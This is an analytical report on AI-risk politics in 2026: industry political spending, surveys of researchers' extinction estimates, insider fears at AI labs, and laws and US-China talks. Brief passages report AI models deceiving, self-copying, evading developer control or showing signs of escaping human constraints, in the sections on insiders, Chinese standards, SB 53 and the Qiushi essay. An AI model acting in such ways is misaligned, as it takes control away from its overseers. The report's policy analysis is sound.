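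A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only disclosed donor to its non-profit arm, which does not have to name the others (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Anthropic required that its donations not be spent on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Other groups on the same side have weaker ties to the companies. One is Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives formed in June 2026. Its backers include union members and AI safety researchers (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

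The networks fought hardest over a congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary. According to Fortune (2026), Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Bores, and groups that favour AI safety spent about $19 million in support. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed. Lasher promised in the victory speech not to take cues from either company, and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI.

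Leading the Future had defeated its target but got little for its money. Such spending is partly meant to deter other politicians from sponsoring AI bills. It may have done so, but there is no record of the politicians who were frightened off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores thought the campaign had the opposite effect and "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In Culpepper's terms, the network had drawn more public attention to a quiet issue.

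### Did influence weaken as people paid attention?

By late October the networks had become cautious. Sledge analysed federal election records and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

Another possible reason is that donors benefit from backing candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how cryptocurrency companies earn gratitude and improve their apparent success rate this way. The main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future copied much of the crypto companies' approach, so it might have spent heavily on safe seats even if voters had loved AI.

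When the network did enter a close race, its candidate lost. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". But most Republicans whom either this network or the safety side backed in the closest races lost, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). So the national swing against their party probably mattered more than what they said about AI.

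Donors' behaviour is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on which party did well that year. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI staff protested, and an adviser to Ron Conway, another early donor, said that Conway regretted donating at all. These details come from Hashim and Irwin, whose publication had reported critically on the network and reportedly helped provoke the protests, but the lack of new donations is in the official filings. In October even Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan).

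The evidence from advertising is less clear. Curi notes that both networks spent heavily on television and digital advertisements that hardly mentioned AI. Both may simply have been trying to win votes when very few people were voting on AI. Culpepper would predict that companies avoid a public argument they expect to lose, but the safety network also avoided the subject, even though public opinion was on its side.

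Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found a spike in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of regulation. Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean greater influence, and it may be a sign of weakness, since a company that usually gets its way has little need to lobby. The spike also fits Culpepper's expectation that business will do better in private meetings than in public.

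The RAISE Act shows how much can change in such meetings. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 with a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation. AI companies and investors lobbied against it, and the governor negotiated changes before signing it that December, including a reduction of that fine to $1 million. Far more people noticed that New York had passed an AI safety law than noticed that the fine had been reduced. If the alarm of September 2026 leads to a federal law, officials will still have to decide which models it covers, who tests them and how large the fines are, possibly long after most voters have gone back to worrying about prices.

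## What do researchers and company insiders believe?

Officials who work out the details of AI rules with little public attention rely heavily on experts, and two large surveys seem to disagree about what those experts think. In one, half of the AI researchers surveyed put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. In the other, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

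### 5% and 3%

The 5% figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Their invitation offered $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress.

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London (UCL) survey. It invited a random sample of people who had written AI papers in a large online archive, and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysed answers came from about 4% of the people invited.

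| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| People invited | about 18,500 | 99,516 |
| Responses | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4%) |
| Question | The probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | 3.4% named existential risk |

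Both results can be true, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of the researchers who rated a list of possible harms thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Similarly, far more voters call extinction likely than name AI as a top issue.

A researcher who answered 5% may not have meant a 5% chance that everyone dies. The question also covered outcomes that leave people alive but powerless, and three quarters of respondents saw a version with no deadline. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people would equal 400 million expected deaths, which would put extinction first for someone ranking dangers by expected deaths alone.

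### What an open question can show

UCL asked an open-ended question, so nobody could pick extinction just because it was on a list. The answers include signs of scepticism. More researchers named hype as their main worry (5.1%) than existential risk, and another 5.4% named public misunderstanding of AI. Asked about AI overall, 87% thought its benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey.

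But what worries people most is weak evidence of how likely they think other outcomes are. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of the same researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most mental work, is inevitable.

The 3% also depends on how the team sorted 3,718 written answers. They counted existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. The three add up to 8.4%, close to misinformation at 8.8%, but the true share may be lower because one answer could count under up to three headings. The team did combine four kinds of misuse, which came to nearly 25%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of the sorting by hand and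 acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement.

Most of the people invited to either survey never replied. If every researcher who ignored AI Impacts thought the risk was zero, fewer than one in ten of those contacted would put it at 5% or more. It is very unlikely that they all thought so, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers some evidence against a large bias. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, so enthusiasts did not produce that figure. This check cannot detect researchers who stayed away because they disapproved of the questions, and at least one prominent researcher stayed away for that reason.

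### Did the wording invite alarm?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the AI Impacts questions after reading them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

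AI Impacts can reply that it asked about extinction in several ways. It asked every respondent a general question that included the assumption, and also asked nearly all of them one of three direct questions, chosen at random, without it.

| What researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming such machines exist | 5% | 9% |
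| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The question that included Dietterich's disputed assumption got the lowest mean, so the assumption probably did not inflate the results. (The format may have lowered that mean, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.)

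Wording did matter in another way, as the median estimate doubled when the question named loss of control as the cause of extinction. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. YouGov's respondents made the same kind of mistake about nuclear weapons.

All four versions also mention extinction and ask for a percentage. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried a different format on a group of college graduates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000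 times lower.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents would shift so far, since many of them gave answers well above 5%, which are unlikely to be clumsy attempts to express a tiny number. The examples may also have lowered the "1 in X" answers. But the researchers' other forecasts were inconsistent too. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

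Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it because the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. AI Impacts concedes that some respondents were thinking of disasters other than extinction.

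The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers do not dismiss the danger, but not that the typical researcher has a settled belief in a 5% chance of extinction.

### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants had months to consider the question, rather than the few minutes researchers spend on it in a survey, and were paid to be accurate and persuasive. The 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them.

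By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high, and debate had barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 predictions that it could check by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress, though they could still be right about extinction.

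The institute later brought together 22 people from the two extremes to look for the source of their disagreement. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Again, neither group changed its estimate much. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together, but even one of the best they found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

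The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was evidently about how soon AI could do such harm rather than whether it ever could.

### The panel of 2026

These estimates all predate the AI of 2026. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers from May and June. The table shows the median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth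 of humanity within five years.

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress here means AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The probability of extinction should be lower than these figures, since a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest alive.

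In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 12%, without assuming any particular speed of AI progress. The 2026 panel gave a lower figure even assuming rapid progress, although AI had advanced enormously in between. The main reason for the difference is probably that the panels recruited different people. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The 2026 panel includes many economists and industry figures.

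The experts' own reasoning may lead them to raise their estimates, because AI has been progressing faster than they expected. Someone who thinks rapid progress makes catastrophe five times likelier should worry more when progress turns out to be rapid. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The experts also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

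The panel's experts apparently expect AI to be both more useful and more dangerous than the public does, at least short of extinction. Among the experts, 57.5% expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. But the median expert also saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an accident or attack that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, while the median member of the public saw a 35% chance.

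### Do sceptics know less?

Estimates tend to be higher among people with a special interest in the subject. The median was 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed and 25% among 59 AI safety leaders who answered a similar question in February 2026. It was higher still in the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, even before the talk. Learning about the danger may convince people that it is real, or people who already believe it is real may be more likely to learn about it.

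Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, favours the first explanation. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew terms from the case for extinction risk, such as Bostrom's "instrumental convergence", and said whether they agreed with statements about AI risk.

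Their opinions fell into two loose groups. Some saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while others saw future AI as an agent that might resist. People familiar with the safety terms were less likely to hold the tool view. For example, 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

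Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. However, familiarity with safety terms was only weakly correlated with opinions. The strongest correlation, between knowing a safety term and rejecting one of the tool statements, was 0.30, so familiarity with that term accounts for about 9% of the variation in that opinion. Knowing about "the AI alignment problem", the most familiar safety term, was barely related to any of the opinions.

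Selection could produce much of the pattern. About ten participants were AI safety researchers, and most of them came through the fellowship that funded the survey. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 10 are safety researchers who all know a term and all reject the idea that AI can always be switched off. Of the other 90, 20 know the term and 70 do not, but 40% of each group accept the idea. Overall, 8 of the 30 people who know the term accept the idea (27%), compared with 28 of the 70 who do not (40%). Knowing the term seems to reduce scepticism, although it makes no difference outside the safety group.

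Field could check this by leaving out the safety researchers. A better test is to teach people something and see whether they change their minds, which Field tried on a small scale. Participants read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their views shifted slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance. This suggests that explaining the basic argument to sceptical experts is not enough to change their minds. It does not show that knowledge is irrelevant, because people learn little from a few minutes' reading.

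Most of Field's participants (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, although 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have held both views, which are consistent if they think the danger is real but smaller than the most alarming warnings suggest.

### Inside the companies

Most of these researchers work at universities and have never seen the most powerful models, which companies test privately before release. On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people said the models' power was outgrowing people's ability to control them. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted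 training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

Company insiders may know things that no outside expert does. But "many" could mean a tenth of the companies' thousands of employees or most of them. Employees could also fear releasing a model without believing that AI threatens extinction, for example because the model could help criminals break into banks.

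Insiders' estimates are scarcer and harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two besides Evan Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These estimates also come from people willing to state them publicly, and someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% has little reason to do so.

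On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The argument for leaving is that talented staff speed up the work they fear and give the company credibility. The counterargument is that somebody has to notice when a model is dangerous and be senior enough to object.

Departures would also change what outsiders can learn from staff opinions. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, if 200 put the risk at 30% and 800 put it at 5%, the average is 10%. If half of the more worried group leave, the average falls to just under 8%, although nobody has changed their mind and the models are no safer.

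### Pay, status and who stays

The most obvious reason for an employee to play down the danger is owning shares in the company. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement once it became public.

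That pressure affected what people said. Money can also affect what they believe, as it seemed to in Babcock's lawsuit experiment. An AI researcher who earns a fortune from building a system has a strong motive to find the arguments for its safety convincing, and may not notice that this motive is affecting their judgment.

Other incentives encourage people to express more fear. Working on a technology that could end the world is more prestigious than working on a better search engine. A safety team can expect a larger budget if managers think the danger is large. Someone who resigns with a frightening warning may lose money but gain an audience of millions, as Jacob Coxon did. Outside the companies, a researcher who depends on grants for preventing AI catastrophe would find it awkward to conclude that no such risk exists.

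Self-selection also affects who works at AI companies. Former OpenAI employees with concerns about safety founded Anthropic, and it has attracted people who share those concerns, so its staff may have been unusually worried before they were paid to work there. Some may be convinced that their own company is more careful than its rivals, which lets them keep working there despite their fears.

Surveys provide only rough evidence of how working in industry affects researchers' views. According to Karanam, about 3% of researchers in both universities and industry named existential risk as their greatest worry. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), but only 18 respondents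 worked in industry. These differences are small, and the results are weak evidence about staff at OpenAI or Anthropic because "industry" includes people who use AI at banks or carmakers and own no shares in an AI developer.

A list experiment could measure what those staff think without asking anyone to admit it. Researchers would give a random half of the employees four harmless statements about work and ask only how many they agree with. The other half would get the same four plus a fifth, "Our strongest model is too dangerous to release." If the first half agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.5, about 40% must agree with the fifth, yet almost nobody would have revealed their own view. Comparing that 40% with the share who say the same thing under their own names would show how much fear employees keep to themselves, but not whether their pay had shaped that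 fear.

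## How far have governments recognised the danger?

Only a government can stop every company in a country from building a dangerous AI model, and none appears to have done so because of the risk of extinction. Many governments have acknowledged that people could lose control of AI, some have set up institutes to study the problem, and a few make companies explain how they deal with it.

### From a mention to a binding limit

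Political recognition has roughly five steps, from a passing mention to a law that limits what companies may develop. Each step commits a government to more than the last, though governments can skip or reverse steps. Strict measures often have aims other than preventing extinction, so the table lists the danger cited for each example.

| Step | Example | Danger named |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Downing Street, May 2023 | "Existential" risk |
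| Official statement | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control, but not extinction |
| Dedicated institution | UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Misuse, loss of control and harm to society |
| Duty to disclose or test | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large-scale death or damage, including from AI that evades control |
| Binding limit on development | Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 (not passed) | A threat to the future of humanity |

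### What politicians say

Nobody seems to have counted how often legislators talk about extinction from AI. The largest study of parliamentary debate on AI, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), is about jobs. It covers 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg searched these for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the speeches that connected AI with work. The share of all speeches that touched on AI rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. Among those AI speeches, the share that dealt with work rose from 18% to about 34%.

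Multiplying these figures shows that speeches on AI and work rose from about 0.19% of all speeches to 0.57%, while speeches on other AI topics rose from 0.87% to 1.13%. Work therefore accounts for about 60% of the growth. The remaining 1.13% covers deepfakes, defence, schools and every other AI topic as well as extinction, so extinction was probably a very small part of parliamentary debate before the summer of 2026.

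Of the speakers' proposed responses to AI's effects on work, 55% were to invest in AI or help people adopt it, and 22% were to regulate or restrict it. Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for country and ideology. If the same is true of extinction risk, some politicians will warn about it in opposition and say less once in office.

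In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Eleven were mainly about long-term risk, a category that included extinction and more speculative dangers. Politicians wrote none of these articles. Academics wrote most of them, and a single mathematician wrote four.

The Swedish study is too small to show that politicians ignored the subject. It attributes 14 articles to politicians but gives the type of risk for only 12. Even if one in ten of politicians' articles about AI dealt with long-term risk, a sample of 12 would include none about 28% of the time. Almost all the articles also predate the Bletchley summit, and editors may prefer articles on extinction to come from professors.

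In May 2023, YouGov surveyed 108 British members of Parliament for the research group Appraise. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% were optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The published results cover topics including jobs, fairness and disinformation, but not extinction.

The campaign group ControlAI later raised extinction risk directly with British politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, describes meetings with more than 70 members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. Most had used chatbots only for simple tasks, and one staff member thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Yet one in three of the politicians agreed to back a public statement that acknowledged the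 extinction risk and called for regulation of the most powerful systems.

This is a campaigner's account of the campaign's own success. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, and the supporters, about 23 in all, are a tiny fraction of these legislatures' members. But signing a public statement is risky, since an opponent can quote it later, so a signature is better evidence than a polite remark. García Martínez found that politicians gave the claim little weight when it came from a campaigner. Showing them the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed the 2023 extinction statement helped.

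The best available count for the US Congress comes from *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. The search found no substantial statement from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The post names 21 members who seemed to take human-level AI seriously, but describes seven of them as concerned mainly with winning the race against China. Representative Don Beyer, one of those who discussed extinction, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance was too large to ignore.

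The author checked the post's quotations but calls the scores noisy. The search also used a 2025 model, so members may have spoken up since. Even so, the results fit *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, an account of a private meeting in April 2026. Members there raised sensitive government data, fake pornography, military use and energy consumption, all of which can greatly worry a politician who isn't thinking about extinction.

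This evidence covers only what politicians say, and a politician may stay silent because of disbelief, lack of interest or fear of ridicule. No published survey appears to have asked legislators how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction. An anonymous survey that asked this, and whether they had ever stated that view publicly, would help to separate these reasons.

### Statements and institutes

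Official recognition grew quickly in 2023. In May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of leading AI companies, and Downing Street acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI for the first time, according to a Guardian report cited in *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023). Britain then hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park in November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the resulting declaration.

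The signatories warned of misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They called some possible harms catastrophic but did not mention extinction. In March 2024, senior researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere went further and signed a statement about "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". Both passages appear in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), a collection of statements by officials and experts. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that influential people in both countries made such statements, but not how common they were.

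In 2024 a Chinese standards committee addressed loss of control over AI alongside other aims. Its document told AI providers to be careful with systems that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Most of the requirements that Wasil and Durgin quote from it are about political censorship, such as suspending users who repeatedly enter "illegal" or "unhealthy" text.

García Martínez quotes the British minister Peter Kyle, who told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". But his government did not introduce a law to prevent it that year.

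Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute soon after the Bletchley summit. The institutes employ specialists to test new models, which gives officials knowledge they would otherwise have to get from the companies. Neither institute received the power to block a release. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names, which became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. The British institute still studies loss of control, so its new name reflects the dangers ministers wanted to stress more than the work its staff do.

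### Laws on disclosure and testing

A government can also require companies to tell it what they are doing. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training and test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which weakened federal recognition of the danger.

California filled part of the gap with SB 53, which applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as a model evading the control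 of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both an AI that escapes control and kills everyone and one that helps a terrorist kill 51 people. The law therefore recognises loss of control but does not treat extinction as a separate problem. It mostly requires companies to publish a safety plan, follow it and report incidents, and it does not stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

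New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, but the negotiations that reduced the fine removed that ban. Illinois passed a comparable law in July 2026 and added annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

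The European Union has gone somewhat further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the official code of practice lists loss of control as one of four such risks they must consider. Companies that sign the code promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This comes close to a limit on development, but signing is voluntary and each company decides what counts as acceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies and restrict sales of their models.

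The US government took its most forceful action in June 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes an executive order that month calling for companies to voluntarily give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. No state law on AI catastrophe allows a government to keep finished models off the market like this. But the Commerce Department's order restricted release rather than development, and export law exists to protect national security and foreign policy rather than humanity in general.

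Several members of Congress have proposed further action on advanced AI. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a federal programme to evaluate it. Sumsub's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safeguards After Researcher’s Warning* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu urged colleagues to pass a bipartisan "AI Kill Switch Bill" after Coxon's resignation. Only the proposal from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban.

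### Trump, Xi and "super intelligence"

A law in one country can't stop a company in another, so talks between the United States and China matter more than most domestic measures. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Officials from the two countries held their first AI dialogue around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting limits (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At the end of that visit, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel could stop a runaway AI from starting a war by mistake, but it doesn't stop either side from building such an AI.

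Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and people present described the results differently. Trump opposed any global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). But they reportedly agreed on some kind of "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

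The most specific account came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said Trump and Xi agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne (2026), *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even if both sides keep to the agreement, it limits how armies use AI but doesn't stop companies from developing more powerful systems.

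The talks have also made official language harder to interpret. CBS News cites the White House as saying that the leaders agreed in September to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Bessent now calls the technology "SI". Mentions of superintelligence in official speeches would therefore rise suddenly in late 2026, even if nobody in government had become more worried about machines that surpass people.

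The clearest recent language about extinction came from China. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it easier for Chinese officials to discuss the subject but does not bind them. It may also serve a diplomatic purpose, since China gains from appearing more responsible than the United States.

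### When a danger to humanity becomes a danger to the nation

Political scientists who study securitisation ask who presents something as a threat to survival, what that person wants to protect, and whether the audience accepts exceptional measures. Which measures follow can depend on what the person wants to protect. Someone who wants to protect humanity from AI will ask every country to slow down, but someone who wants to protect the United States from Chinese AI may ask American companies to speed up.

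*Existential Security* (2020), by the political scientist Nathan Sears, proposed a security policy designed to protect humanity instead of individual nations. His later dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, tried to explain why governments rarely follow such a policy. There is no world government to act for humanity, so the result depends on the great powers. Their leaders may be able to agree on a remedy if they accept that humanity as a whole is in danger, but if they see the danger mainly in terms of national security, they will fear their rivals more than the technology.

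Sears named three conditions that push leaders towards the national view: an unstable balance of power, influential people at home who promote that view, and leaders who believe in it. He drew on the failure in the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control, the ban on biological weapons, and AI since 2014.

By these conditions, AI is a hard case. China has been catching up with the United States, so neither can take its position for granted. Companies and security officials in both countries have reasons to emphasise the race, and Trump has said that he worries about losing it but not about extinction. Beall (2025) told a House committee in June that the country was in two races, one against China and one of "humanity against time and our own creation". Beall said that the second got less attention because it was harder to understand.

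The two governments' behaviour in 2026 mostly fits Sears's argument. In the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. These rules are among the strictest binding limits on AI development in force, but their purpose is to slow a rival. Rivalry also affects how each side interprets the other's offers. When Washington proposed talks on AI, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the proposal to American fear that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

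A leader who fears both AI and a rival country can have reason to sign an agreement to stop development, even if stopping alone would be a mistake. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone if both countries race, a 4% chance if only the rival does, and no chance if both stop, and considers falling behind a twentieth as bad as extinction. On these numbers, stopping alone would be a mistake because it would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point but leave the country behind, which the leader considers as bad as adding five points to that risk. Compared with racing, an agreement to stop would leave the leader the equivalent of five points better off if the rival complied and four points worse off if it cheated. The leader should sign if the chance of cheating is below five ninths, or about 56%.

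If the leader thinks the risks are a tenth as large (0.5% and 0.4%), the agreement gains the leader only half a point if the rival complies and loses 4.9 points if the rival cheats. The leader should sign only if the chance of cheating is below about 9%. So a leader who takes the danger more seriously can accept a deal with a much less trustworthy rival. Inspections that make cheating harder would help in both cases.

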